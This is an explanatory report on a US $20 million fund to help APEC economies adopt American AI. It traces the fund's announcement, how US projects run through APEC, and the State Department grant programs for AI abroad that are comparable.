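# The US $20 million fund for American AI adoption in APEC economies

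## The announcement and what is on record

The $20 million fund is a United States commitment to help other members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) adopt artificial intelligence (AI) from American companies. APEC is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States, China, Japan, Russia and most of Southeast Asia. Casey Mace, who represents the United States in APEC, brought the fund to public attention in February 2026, when APEC officials had just finished ten days of meetings in Guangzhou, in southern China. Reuters reported from the city on 12 February, in *US pushes AI funding, fisheries tech at APEC amid China rivalry* (2026), that Mace said Washington "had launched" the $20 million fund.

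Mace is a career diplomat with more than 23 years in the State Department. According to *Casey Mace*, his biography on the Korea Economic Institute of America's website, he became US senior official for APEC in August 2025, after three years as a senior diplomat at the embassy in Singapore. He also oversees the economic policy office in the department's East Asian and Pacific bureau. That office would be a logical choice to manage the fund, though this is a guess.

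Nearly everything public about the fund comes from Mace, whose remarks are available in a Reuters paraphrase and in the transcript of a State Department briefing, published on 18 February. In the briefing, Mace calls the money an "AI initiative" and says it was announced "last year" (2025). If that date is right, the fund was announced at least six weeks before Reuters reported it. Mace also mentions a further $10 million for the program that funds US projects in APEC.

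### How APEC works

APEC began in 1989. APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026) describes it as a regional economic forum set up to make use of the region's growing interdependence. APEC's members call themselves economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan each take part in their own right, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

APEC cannot compel its members to act, and their commitments are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text, and each government carries out its commitments in its own way and at its own pace. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called this the "APEC way" when he opened the senior officials' session in Guangzhou, and in APEC's *Minister Wang Yi to Senior Officials* (2026) he defines it as "building consensus through consultation". The 21 members seem unlikely to agree by that method to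 finance one member's products, but a government can spend its own money on its own program and promote it at APEC meetings.

The chair changes every year. South Korea held it in 2025, and China holds it for the third time in 2026. APEC (2025) named Viet Nam as host for 2027 and Mexico for 2028, with Singapore, Japan, Chile, Papua New Guinea and Peru to follow between 2030 and 2034. The host picks the year's theme and priorities and chairs the main meetings. For 2026 China chose the theme "Building an Asia-Pacific Community to Prosper Together" and the priorities of openness, innovation and cooperation. Mace was therefore promoting American AI at a meeting chaired by the chief competitor of the United States.

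APEC's senior officials, one for each economy, meet several times a year to review the work of its committees and working groups and to prepare for the ministers' meetings, which are held by sector. The heads of government meet at the end of the year. The Guangzhou gathering, formally the First Senior Officials' Meeting and Related Meetings, was the first of the senior officials' meetings for 2026. APEC (2026) announced about 60 meetings, workshops and committee sessions there between 1 and 10 February, including sessions of the Ocean and Fisheries Working Group and the Digital Economy Steering Group, which deals with data flows, online safety and AI. Senior officials met again in Shanghai and Dalian, and the ministers responsible for digital policy and AI met in July.

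The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, reported for the Associated Press that a three-way meeting of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin overshadowed the summit's talk of trade and AI. The summit closed with a text called the Shenzhen Outlook. It brought no change in tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

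Senior officials' meetings deal with agendas and drafts, so they are an odd place to look for a major announcement. In its release on the close of the Guangzhou meeting, APEC reported that officials had looked at ways to deepen cooperation on AI and strengthen digital infrastructure and skills, but it did not mention an American fund. The omission probably means little, because APEC would be unlikely to promote one member's national program in a release on behalf of all 21.

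### What else the United States brought to Guangzhou

The fund was one item on a US agenda that was mostly about selling. The clearest public outline of that agenda is *Promoting Balanced Trade Through APEC*, an editorial on Mace's briefing from Voice of America (VOA), the US government's broadcaster. VOA describes a US delegation of more than 50 people from government and the private sector, with an agenda in Guangzhou covering American technology, farm goods, energy exports and "U.S.-business-friendly economic policies". Mace wanted APEC partners to open their markets further to American exports, and in that context he presented the AI fund as a way to get American technology used across the region.

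Mace repeated this message through the year. Bloomberg Law's *US Diplomat Dangles Energy Diversification to Asia-Pacific Group* (2026) reports that on 22 May he told Bloomberg TV that the APEC economies together formed an "enormous market" for American goods and services, worth about $1.5 trillion the year before. His main example that day was liquefied natural gas. In the Chinese city of Suzhou, he told CNBC, "We're very active in promoting U.S. AI options and solutions." CNBC's *U.S. pushes its AI in China and Asia after Trump-Xi meeting* adds that China was racing to build alternatives that are often cheaper. Mace also led the delegation to the senior officials' meeting in Dalian. Observatorio Global's *Washington pushes 'America first' agenda in Apec talks* lists the State Department's stated aims there as removing barriers for American businesses, encouraging reciprocal trade and supporting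 jobs at home.

Deregulation was another item, which VOA described in general terms as work with countries in the region to improve the business environment. The White House had already urged an APEC audience to regulate AI lightly. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the forum's digital and AI ministers' meeting in Incheon, South Korea, on 5 August 2025. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) offered the economies a choice between a "European model of fear and overregulation" and a deal with the United States. Trump took the same position in Shenzhen fifteen months later, when he promised the other leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. The American pitch combines light rules with American products, which are easier to sell to governments that regulate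 AI lightly.

The remaining item was fishing. Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing is the standard phrase for catches that break a country's rules, go unrecorded or take place where no effective rules apply. Washington regards it as a threat to food security and to the control that Pacific states have over their own waters. Ruth Perry, a senior State Department official for oceans and science, spoke to Reuters about it on 10 February, the day the Guangzhou meeting closed. American companies, she said, were developing tools to help governments watch their waters:

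- satellite tracking of vessels
- AI-based analysis of the resulting data
- acoustic detection systems
- ocean buoys fitted with sensors

Software that picks out suspicious vessels from satellite data would help a small island state with a vast fishing zone and very few patrol boats send them where they are needed. Perry tied the argument for such tools to China, which she called "a perpetrator". She said the size of its fleet "can't be ignored across the Pacific" and pointed to reports that the state coordinates the fleet's activities to an unusual degree. She was more guarded about China's revised fisheries law, which was due to take effect in May. She thought Chinese officials were saying the right things, and said Washington wanted to see whether they would act on them.

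Reuters put China's distant-water fleet, the vessels that fish far from home, at 18,000, after correcting an early version of the story that overstated the number a thousandfold. The error remains in some copies, including one that Saving Seafood (2026) posted on 12 February. *China's Global Fishing Offensive* (2026), by the majority staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave a lower range of 2,000 to 16,000 vessels a month earlier, even though it included foreign-flagged boats and boats with ties to China's maritime militia. The wide range suggests that the total depends heavily on what is counted. The committee staff still concluded that the fleet is the largest in the world.

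The fisheries pitch had one advantage over the AI fund because APEC had already asked for something like it. In the chair's statement from the 2025 meeting of ocean ministers, APEC (2025) called on members to support robust monitoring, surveillance and enforcement at sea, and urged them to keep developing technical capacity against illegal fishing. American firms could present their products as an answer to that request. No public source connects the fisheries tools with the $20 million, although AI-based vessel monitoring seems to fit the fund's stated purpose.

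### Launched in Guangzhou, or announced in 2025?

Many readers of the February coverage believed that Washington had unveiled a new fund in Guangzhou. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters story under its own headline, "Washington unveils $20m AI fund at APEC amid China rivalry". The reading is natural because the story covers that week's meetings and opens with the administration promoting AI exports.

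The Reuters sentence does not support it, however. "Had launched" is reported speech, so it shows only that the launch came before Mace spoke to the reporter, whether by an hour or by several months. The sentence is also not a direct quotation, so the words "launched" and "fund" may be the reporter's. The transcript is better evidence for the date because it records Mace's own words, and there Mace places the announcement in the previous year.

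VOA's editorial also has "last year", but it is a summary of the same briefing, so it is not independent confirmation. VOA also mistakenly wrote that APEC announced the $20 million initiative, which Reuters attributed to the Trump administration. A forum that needs China's consent is very unlikely to have funded American AI. VOA probably confused two similar names. At a meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, from 31 October to 1 November 2025, the leaders of all 21 economies endorsed a statement that APEC (2025) published as the APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative. That statement is separate from Mace's "AI initiative", although searches for one will often return the other.

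Both versions can be true, because governments often announce a sum months before opening it to applicants, and an official might fairly call the later step a launch. However, there is no public record of such a step around the Guangzhou meeting. The safest account is that Washington announced the money in 2025 and Mace promoted it in February 2026.

The United States decided to commit the money in 2025, when South Korea, a US ally, chaired APEC and the administration was assembling its wider AI export policy under an executive order of July that year. That date weakens the interpretation that Washington devised the fund as a reply to China's year as chair. Washington still chose to talk about the fund in China, and Reuters had good reason to place it in the rivalry between the two countries.

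The fund's exact announcement date in 2025 is uncertain because the original announcement has not been found, but it was more likely after 5 August than before. On that day, Kratsios gave a speech in Incheon devoted to getting American AI into APEC economies. He listed the federal financial tools on offer, including direct loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance, technical assistance and feasibility studies, but did not mention a $20 million fund. He probably would have mentioned it to that audience if it had existed. The leaders' week in Gyeongju would be the natural occasion for the announcement. After the 2024 summit, the U.S. Department of State issued a fact sheet on American achievements in APEC that was detailed enough to include a set of principles on food waste. A 2025 counterpart would be the first place to look for the fund, but none has been found.

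| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan; Trump signs an order to promote exports of American AI | Kratsios |
| 5 August 2025 | Kratsios offers American AI to APEC ministers in Incheon and names no $20 million fund | Kratsios |
| August 2025 | Mace becomes US senior official for APEC | KEI |
| 31 October–1 November 2025 | APEC leaders meet in Gyeongju and endorse the APEC AI Initiative | APEC |
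| 2025, day unknown | Washington announces the $20 million | Mace, in the briefing transcript |
| 1–10 February 2026 | Senior officials and working groups meet in Guangzhou | APEC |
| 12 February 2026 | Reuters reports that the administration "had launched" the fund | Reuters |
| 18 February 2026 | The transcript of Mace's briefing appears, with "last year" and the further $10 million | State Department transcript |
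| 22 May 2026 | Mace promotes US exports to APEC economies on Bloomberg TV | Bloomberg Law |
| 19 November 2026 | APEC leaders meet in Shenzhen | Castillo and Kurtenbach |

### What the record leaves out

Mace's remarks give only an amount, a purpose and an approximate date. An outsider could find much more about an ordinary federal grant program, usually in the notice inviting applications and later in the public record of awards. Some of that information is missing here.

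- The legal name. Reuters wrote "fund" and Mace said "initiative". A fund may be a standing pool of money with its own rules, or just a sum that an agency has set aside. "Initiative" has no fixed legal meaning at all, and officials sometimes use it for a bundle of projects that already had money. Without a formal title, nobody can search federal spending records for the program with any confidence.
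- The account, meaning the line in the federal budget that supplies the money. The account determines what an agency may lawfully spend the money on and when its authority to spend it runs out. It would also settle whether the $20 million was new or came out of something else, and whether it covers one year or several.
- The eligible economies. Read literally, "partner economies" takes in all 20 other members, China and Russia among them. A grant to China is hard to imagine, since in the same Reuters story a State Department spokesperson accused Chinese AI of spreading propaganda and censorship. Whether rich members such as Japan and Singapore qualify alongside Papua New Guinea or Peru is an open question, and the answer would affect how far the money goes.
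- The recipients. The money might go to ministries, universities or small businesses in the partner economies, to American contractors who train them, or to the companies that sell the AI. Each of these would count as supporting adoption.
- The deadlines. No public document gives a date for applications, for awards or for the end of the work. By early December 2026 at least eleven months had passed since the announcement, so a first round of applications could have opened and closed already, or the agency in charge might not yet have invited any.

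## How a United States project runs through APEC

The fund's rules are not available, but good public records show how American money usually reaches APEC. They suggest where the $20 million could go and what records it would leave. APEC (2021) describes its side of the process in the *Guidebook on APEC Projects* and still lists that edition as its key document on project policy.

### From Congress to a workshop

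Washington pays for many of its APEC activities itself, on subjects from agricultural biotechnology to counterfeit medical devices. APEC calls these self-funded projects. They go through seven steps:

1. Congress votes money for foreign assistance and divides it into accounts. The State Department's *NEA/AC Regional Annual Program Statement*, an invitation to apply for grants in the Middle East, draws on two of them, Economic Support Funds and the National Security Investment Program. It offers $190 million "pending availability of funds", so the department can publicize a sum before the money is in hand.
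2. The State Department assigns part of an account to one of its bureaus. For APEC work this is the Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs, where Mace works.
3. The bureau hires a contractor or awards a grant. A contractor delivers services that the government has ordered, while a grantee carries out a project that the government has agreed to support. On recent US projects in APEC the contractor is the Cadmus Group, an American consulting firm.
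4. A US official, with the contractor's help, writes a proposal of no more than four pages. The official may also look for co-sponsors, meaning other economies that back the project and may contribute staff, a venue, case studies or money.
5. The proposal goes to the APEC committee or working group that deals with the subject. Its members approve or reject it by consensus.
6. The contractor finds speakers, drafts the agenda and runs the workshop or study.
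7. The official in charge, whom APEC calls the project overseer, reports on the results. APEC strongly encourages a completion report for self-funded projects but does not require one.

A pilot, in which a ministry or hospital tries out an AI system, would be unusual at step 6. APEC projects are typically workshops, training, research and publications meant to improve member governments' policies and skills. The United States could pay for a pilot in Peru or Thailand without going through APEC, because it would need only a willing partner there. Such a pilot would still help an APEC economy adopt American AI, but it would not appear in APEC's project records.

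### Who controls the money

APEC also has its own money for projects. Members' compulsory contributions pay for the General Project Account. Voluntary contributions pay for an account for trade and investment projects and for the APEC Support Fund, which has a general fund and more than a dozen sub-funds for particular subjects. APEC estimated that these accounts together had $14.2 million available for the second project session of 2026, less than the $20 million in the American AI fund. None of the sub-funds is for AI, but the one for digital innovation, with $889,500 available, could cover it.

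To compete for this money, an economy first submits a short concept note with at least two co-sponsors who have agreed in writing. Members of the forum responsible for the account then check whether the note is eligible, and any one economy can block it for that session by finding it ineligible. They score the eligible notes on five criteria, with 30 percent of the marks for how well the project fits the account's priorities. APEC funds the notes in order of score until the money runs out. The successful economies then write full proposals, which the APEC Secretariat checks for quality. The Budget and Management Committee can approve up to $200,000, and anything larger goes to senior officials.

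| | Self-funded project | Project paid from the common accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The proposing economy, or another source such as a company | Members' compulsory and voluntary contributions |
| When to apply | At any time | In set project sessions |
| Co-sponsors | Optional in practice | At least two |
| Approval | Consensus in one forum | Endorsement, eligibility check, scoring, then committee or senior officials |
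| Quality check by the Secretariat | No | Yes |
| Limit on APEC's share | Not applicable | $100,000 to $150,000 in many accounts |
| Control of spending | The project overseer alone | The overseer, under APEC's payment rules |
| Completion report | Encouraged | Compulsory |

A donor that pays for its own project therefore chooses the subject, the contractor and the budget. The other members can veto the project at the start but have little influence after that. The donor must still follow APEC's rules on publications and logo use, and the Secretariat holds the copyright in anything published. Economies also "may not seek to gain financially" from a project. The guidebook's example is charging a registration fee, so a workshop with American AI companies on the panel would probably be allowed. The 20 other members would be less likely to approve an overt sales event.

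The United States has put little into the common accounts. Its listed voluntary contributions since 1997 total about $5.6 million across six accounts, compared with about $14.7 million from China across five and $45 million from Japan to the trade and investment account alone. A $20 million American contribution would stand out in accounts of this size, so the AI money has almost certainly not gone into them.

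The United States does draw on APEC's accounts, however. APEC's *Realizing the Transformative Potential of Cloud Technologies* (2025) describes a US project worth $301,028, with $191,028 from the digital innovation sub-fund and $110,000 from co-funding. The listed contributors to that sub-fund are South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, so American allies and partners are paying for most of the project. The money pays for three one-day workshops, on training workers, supplying data centers with energy and moving data across borders, followed by a summary report of five to seven pages. The organizers will also survey participants a year later to see whether any policies changed. A second US project, on regulatory barriers, has a similar split, with $100,363 from APEC's accounts and $90,000 in co-funding (APEC, 2025).

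### An American AI project in 2026

The clearest recent example of a self-funded AI project is "APEC Digital Trade Policy Dialogues and AI Innovation", number CTI_01_2026S. CTI stands for the Committee on Trade and Investment, the APEC body that sponsors the project, and the final S appears to mark it as self-funded. APEC (2026) lists the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements, as the organization in charge. Australia, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand are the co-sponsors.

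The project runs from 1 March 2026 to 30 September 2027 and has three outputs:

- a trade policy dialogue in 2026, at which officials and company representatives discuss AI and digital trade
- a collection of case studies with AI success stories, challenges and recommendations
- a second dialogue in 2027, intended to advance the APEC AI Initiative and draw attention to promising examples from the region

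The end date is the last day of the US government's financial year, so the American budget may have determined the timetable. A completion report is due after that date.

The database lists the project as under way, so the committee must have approved it without an objection from China. The wording of the project summary probably helped. It describes the aim as supporting "industry-led AI innovation", which fits the light-regulation message US officials took to Incheon and Guangzhou, but it does not mention American products. It also ties the work to two texts APEC members had already agreed.

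Malaysia co-sponsors the US project and also a Chinese one that took the same self-funded route in 2026, a policy dialogue on the data flows needed for AI development (APEC, 2026). Backing both is an easy way for a government to hear from both powers, so co-sponsorship should not be read as taking Washington's side.

The database lists the cost of CTI_01_2026S as $0.00. Two events and a set of case studies, with a contractor involved for 19 months, cannot have cost nothing. The figure should not mean "nothing from APEC" either, because the standard cover sheet for self-funded projects has a line for the total cost. Most likely, the State Department is paying through its existing arrangement with Cadmus and nobody entered a separate budget for this project. The cost box lacks the asterisk that apparently marks required boxes, so it may have been left blank and displayed as zero.

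Other American entries support this reading. APEC also shows $0.00 for a US Department of Energy project that includes an in-person workshop (APEC, 2026) and for a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration (APEC, 2026). Both entries list Cadmus as a contact. But APEC's *Strengthening ICT Resilience* (2026), another self-funded US project with a Cadmus contact, gives a cost of $272,500 for a report and a series of workshops on communications networks. That figure and the cloud project's $301,028 suggest that the AI dialogues will cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

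### US-APEC RISE and the Cadmus Group

The Cadmus contact on CTI_01_2026S is the "chief of party", or team leader, of US-APEC RISE, the program through which the State Department does much of its APEC work. The fullest public description of RISE is a Cadmus Group job advertisement, *Associate-International Affairs Group*. The program is meant to improve economic policy across the Asia-Pacific, advance regional cooperation and "expand markets for U.S. goods and services". Its staff analyze policy, write case studies, train officials and organize workshops for APEC economies. The East Asian and Pacific bureau manages the program, and Cadmus carries it out under work plans and budgets that require approval.

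American contractors were doing this kind of work long before RISE. The scope of work for an *Asia Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) Technical Assistance and Training Facility* required a contractor to supply experts to the APEC Secretariat and member economies. In 2013 the US government began a successor project. *U.S.-APEC Technical Assistance to Advance Regional Integration* (2015), from USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, describes the project as supporting both American and APEC policy aims. USAID's partner on the project was Nathan Associates, a consulting firm whose contact person worked from the Secretariat's address in Singapore.

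Nathan, which later became part of Cadmus, also won the next contract, US Support for Economic Growth in Asia (US-SEGA), worth up to $24 million over five years, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Nathan to Help USAID, State Dept Promote Economic Growth Policies*. The Cadmus Group's *US Support for Economic Growth in Asia (US-SEGA)* describes a six-year program with one component for APEC, another for USAID's country offices and a third for the effects of COVID-19. The program already aimed to expand markets for American goods and services, so the commercial purpose of RISE is not new.

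In March 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the agency included US-SEGA in a list of terminated awards (USAID, 2025). RISE was in place by the time APEC recorded the cloud project, which had a start date of 1 October 2025. RISE has the same contractor as US-SEGA and nearly identical aims, so it is very likely the same work under a new name, with the State Department now in charge of the contractor. However, no public document states that RISE replaced US-SEGA.

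RISE's budget is not public. US-SEGA could spend at most an average of $4.8 million a year, and some of that went to work outside APEC. If RISE has a similar budget, the further $10 million Mace mentioned would fund it for about two years.

Mace probably meant RISE. He described the program as the one that funds US projects in APEC, and RISE or its Cadmus staff appear in the entries for all six American projects described above. His bureau also manages RISE. But he did not name it, and no budget document confirms the link. He mentioned the $10 million in addition to the $20 million, so the AI money probably has a separate budget. The State Department could still hire Cadmus to spend it.

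### The search for the fund's own projects

No known project or award draws on the $20 million fund. The closest candidate is CTI_01_2026S, which deals with AI and began a few weeks after Mace's remarks. But its entry does not mention the fund, and RISE's involvement is enough to explain the project's US funding.

The Department of Energy's project is the other American AI entry, and it does not mention the fund either. The project runs from May to December 2026 and covers the electricity that AI data centers need. Two online meetings between governments and companies inform a short analysis, which officials then discuss at a workshop. Like the trade dialogues, the project could make it easier for American companies to sell AI in the region. But it does not provide anyone with an AI system, so it does less than an adoption fund would be expected to do.

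Grants.gov, the website where US agencies invite applications for grants, has several State Department notices from 2026 on AI abroad. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* (2026) is the closest to the fund in purpose. It deals with obstacles to adopting AI internationally and is not confined to one region. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) had an application deadline of 20 August. The U.S. Mission to ASEAN's *Y-AI* (2026) is for a single workshop in Southeast Asia. Nothing yet connects any of the three with the fund, though part of the fund could be going through one of them under another name. A fourth notice, the Bureau of South and Central Asian Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence for American Competitiveness and Economic Security (AI-ACES) in South Asia* (2026), can be ruled out because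 no South Asian country belongs to APEC.

These results do not prove that the money is unspent. APEC's *All Approved Projects* lists many projects besides the American ones described here, and a project could draw on the fund without naming it. The search also did not cover USAspending, the federal government's public record of contracts and grants, where an award might be listed under the recipient's name with only a general description of the work. The RISE contract should be there too, and its budget and any increase of about $10 million would help settle what Mace meant.

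## What State Department grants for AI adoption pay for

No public document links the $20 million fund to any of the State Department's published grants for AI abroad, so these grants are only comparisons. They are still the best guide to what the department means by supporting adoption. Each grant has a funding notice explaining what the money is for, who may apply and how much is available. Several of the grants have almost the same aim as the fund Reuters described.

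Most of the grants pay for advice, training and introductions to American companies, and a few also pay for hardware and software. The money normally goes to an organization that carries out the work for the partner government.

### Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption

The closest match to the fund is *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which handles the State Department's diplomacy on digital technology. It appeared on Grants.gov on 12 March, a month after Mace's remarks in Guangzhou. The bureau offered a single award of $4 million for a project of up to 36 months and closed applications on 11 May.

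The program is worldwide, but the bureau may prefer applicants with experience and contacts in Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands. These regions only partly overlap with APEC, which includes seven Southeast Asian countries but only one Pacific Island country, Papua New Guinea. The notice does not mention APEC.

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy is open about the commercial purpose. It wants to prepare partner countries for AI so that they will "ultimately purchase and integrate" American products, and it names the American AI Exports Program as one way for them to do so. The project has three objectives:

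- **Strategies.** Partner governments write national AI strategies that match the US approach, with timetables and institutions to carry them out.
- **Rules.** They remove legal and administrative barriers to AI investment and set up regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under official supervision before full rules apply.
- **People.** Officials learn to configure and run AI systems, and then use them in their own agencies.

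The bureau lists activities the project "could include", none of them compulsory, and invites applicants to add their own. Most of the suggested activities are advisory, such as assessing a country's readiness for AI, helping to draft its strategy, or finding the laws that slow adoption. One is a "regulatory hackathon", at which officials and developers work out solutions to a particular legal problem together. Only a few activities would give officials access to AI. The recipient could give trained officials cloud credits, software licenses and development tools, or set up a center inside a government where they can use computing power and data securely. It could also connect a sandbox with American companies that want to test a product.

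If the recipient worked with a health ministry in the Philippines, for example, its consultants might assess the ministry's data and equipment, help write the health chapter of a national AI strategy, and train 30 officials. The officials might then get a few months of free cloud computing and meet American suppliers. If the ministry then wanted a permanent system, it would probably have to buy one from its own budget. With $4 million to spend over three years, perhaps in several countries, the recipient could not equip many ministries.

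The recipient must report to the bureau every quarter. The standard measures include:

- deals that the project supported, their value once final, and how many involve a US company
- strategies, studies, laws and policies that the project helped to produce, and how many laws and policies governments formally adopted
- people trained, and how many of them show better knowledge or skill
- events held and organizations reached

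Most of these measures count activity. The value of deals and the number of laws adopted come closer to results, but no standard measure counts the AI systems that a government still uses a year later, so a project could do well on the standard list without leaving a working AI system behind. The bureau lists the sustained operation of AI systems among its expected outcomes, and it can add measures when it settles the final list with the recipient. Application scoring has a similar weakness. An applicant can earn 30 of 100 points for its organizational capacity, but only five for its monitoring plan and five for benefits that outlast the grant.

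### Lighter rules, with exceptions

The bureau wants the program to oppose "excessive and onerous regulation", which it regards as a threat to private innovation and American leadership in technology. Kratsios took the same position in Incheon.

The program also supports some regulation. The recipient may help governments write policies on privacy, data governance and algorithmic transparency (telling people how an automated system reaches its results). The bureau also wants partners to adopt export controls and security checks on foreign investment, to protect technology from "countries and entities of concern". A government that followed all this advice would loosen its rules for American AI products while tightening those on dealings with China.

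The bureau asks for a "level playing field" for American industry, which is in some tension with its aim of limiting the influence and adoption of Chinese models and standards. A ministry that wants the cheapest suitable product may notice that its free advisers favor American products.

The bureau also wants to counter what it calls China's "false narrative" that the United States restricts its partners' access to AI. The narrative has some basis, because Washington does control exports of advanced AI chips. But the controls mainly target China, and most APEC governments can already buy American AI software and cloud services. The bureau does not say how to rebut the narrative. Free cloud credits would be a practical way, and the recipient must make the US government's funding easy to recognize whatever approach it takes.

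### How the purpose changed after 2024

Two years earlier, the same bureau offered a very similar grant for a very different purpose. Under *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*, which had a deadline of 10 August 2024, it sought one organization to spend $3 million over 36 months. The main goal was to show "visible U.S. leadership on AI at United Nations institutions" and build support for safe, secure and trustworthy AI as described in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

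The 2024 recipient had to organize workshops and training at or around UN events and help civil society groups attend, so that the groups could take part in international discussions on AI. Optional activities included assessing the effects of AI tools on human rights. The bureau wanted the project to reach 12 to 24 countries across six regions, which would have left at most $250,000 per country.

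By 2026 the bureau had dropped the UN work. The newer notice mentions the UN only in a ban on funding its agency for Palestinian refugees, and human rights only in a standard legal clause on foreign security forces. It still mentions civil society, but as one of the groups that governments should consult on their strategies. The bureau also made foreign non-profits and international organizations ineligible, so only US non-profits and companies can now apply.

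Still, the change is smaller than the titles suggest. The 2024 money came from the Countering PRC (People's Republic of China) Influence Fund, so rivalry with China was already a reason for the spending. According to its notice, the 2024 grant was also part of a wider US program to expand markets for American digital goods and services. Even the work on a UN ethics recommendation had to be "consistent with U.S. policy preferences". Many of the measures are also the same, including the numbers of people trained and strategies improved. The main difference is that sales are now the stated goal, and the recipient must now report the value of deals.

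Other parts of the department have made the same shift. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a June 2026 summit. According to IANS, Helberg argued that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction.

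### Grants that deliver technology

A government can get actual equipment through the State Department's *Technology Gateway Program (TECHGATE)*, which opened to applicants in the summer of 2025. It offers up to $25 million over three years to one American organization, which buys American and other trusted technology for foreign governments. The process has five steps:

1. A foreign government asks for help, and the State Department or a US embassy passes the request to the organization.
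2. The organization assesses what the government needs and whether it could afford to keep the technology running.
3. It proposes a solution with a cost estimate, which the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy must approve.
4. It buys, ships and installs the technology and trains the staff who will use it.
5. It helps the government plan how to pay for the technology after the assistance ends.

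One of the five categories of technology is "AI Enablement", which covers computing hardware designed for AI, tools for preparing data, AI models, and applications for particular tasks. The other four include laptops, firewalls, satellite terminals and parts for undersea cables. AI has no fixed share. Recipients are mainly civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as utilities.

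TECHGATE is probably not the $20 million fund. It is a $25 million worldwide program, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. Of that money, $12 million is for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia, which leaves $13 million for all other regions. There are some reasons to link the two, since TECHGATE dates from 2025 and helps governments adopt American technology. Cadmus, the firm that carries out US-APEC RISE, also announced on 26 February that it had won the TECHGATE award, two weeks after the Reuters story (Cadmus, 2026). The department could still use TECHGATE to buy AI systems for APEC economies.

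The Bureau of South and Central Asian Affairs' AI-ACES program funds both equipment and advice. The bureau planned one award of $2 million to $5 million for work in at least three of seven South Asian countries. The recipient would select and buy American AI technology for critical infrastructure and other important sectors, coach the organizations that use it, and advise governments on policy. The bureau would choose the sectors with the recipient and the host governments.

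AI-ACES has clearer targets than Fueling AI. By the end of the program, the bureau expects:

- at least three South Asian countries to have adopted data governance and cybersecurity standards that address the risks of Chinese-linked technology
- at least 100 small and medium-sized businesses to have staff trained and certified to set up American AI for governments and critical infrastructure
- at least three US partners in the Indo-Pacific to have bought American IT equipment and technologies in place of Chinese-linked alternatives

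The last target is the most demanding because a partner has to make a purchase. But "IT equipment" is a broad term, so an order for ordinary servers might count. Even the maximum award would give the recipient less than $1.7 million for each of three countries, which is very little for AI in an electricity grid or a port.

The largest offer, described in MeriTalk's *State Dept Advances Full Stack AI Exports With $200M Indo Pacific Fund*, is an "Edge AI" package of up to $200 million for smartphones, ten times the size of the APEC fund. The department announced it in February 2026 and invited proposals from mobile network operators and phone manufacturers until 20 May. Recipients would distribute affordable smartphones that can run AI and use a "trusted" operating system, such as Android or iOS. Here adoption means use by ordinary consumers. The awards depend on Congress providing the money.

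### Workshops, fellowships and exchanges

Other grants fund programs for individuals. The U.S. Mission to ASEAN offered up to $250,000 for its Y-AI workshop, planned for February 2027, for up to 80 alumni of the Young Southeast Asian Leaders Initiative (YSEALI), a US exchange program. This comes to about $3,100 per participant. The workshop is meant to help them use and promote American AI and other technology in their policy work. Applicants had 12 days to respond, from 23 June to 5 July.

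In South Korea, the US embassy is funding a "Prosperity Stack Fellowship" for up to 20 teams of entrepreneurs aged 18 to 35. Govly's *U.S. Embassy Seoul Solicits Accelerator Program to Promote American AI Technology* (2023) describes online workshops, an AI camp, mentoring, and extra project support for up to five of the teams. The listing doesn't include the grant amount. Its posting date of October 2023 is probably an error, because the grant has a 2026 reference number and a deadline of 13 July 2026.

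The State Department's *FY2026 TechLeaders* program brings people to the United States instead. According to Sweetspot, a website that summarizes government tenders, it has $1.5 million to place about 60 foreign participants with American companies and mentors for five weeks. Its fields include AI, biotechnology, space and farming. The budget averages about $25,000 per participant, which also covers return exchanges and an accelerator program.

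None of these three programs gives a government an AI system. Their value to Washington depends on whether participants later influence what their employers buy or what their governments regulate. That influence could take years to appear.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership, begun in December 2025, to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and shipping. Its grant for AI is larger than the APEC fund but has a different purpose. The State Department's *Pax Silica Programming* offers up to $50 million for a platform that checks cargo containing AI hardware, chips or critical minerals. The department calls the resulting route a "Silicon Highway". In outline, it would work like this:

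1. Customs authorities load shipping data into the platform, and AI looks for anomalies.
2. AI models compare x-ray images and photographs of the cargo with what the shipper declared.
3. Shippers whose goods pass can join a register of trusted companies and use a "Fast Lane" through customs.
4. A tamper-resistant digital log records who has handled the goods, from the freight facility to the destination port.

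The platform's main aim is to make trade in AI hardware faster and more secure, but it also involves some AI adoption because it would give customs officers an AI tool and training. The first phase is in Panama, which is not an APEC member. Helberg told Bloomberg that he chose Panama after a visit in May and because of the country's interest, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

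APEC economies could join in the second phase. Eight of the 21 priority economies are APEC members: Australia, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. According to the State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants, the $50 million has to cover both phases, and the department will choose the second phase's beneficiaries only after the first phase succeeds.

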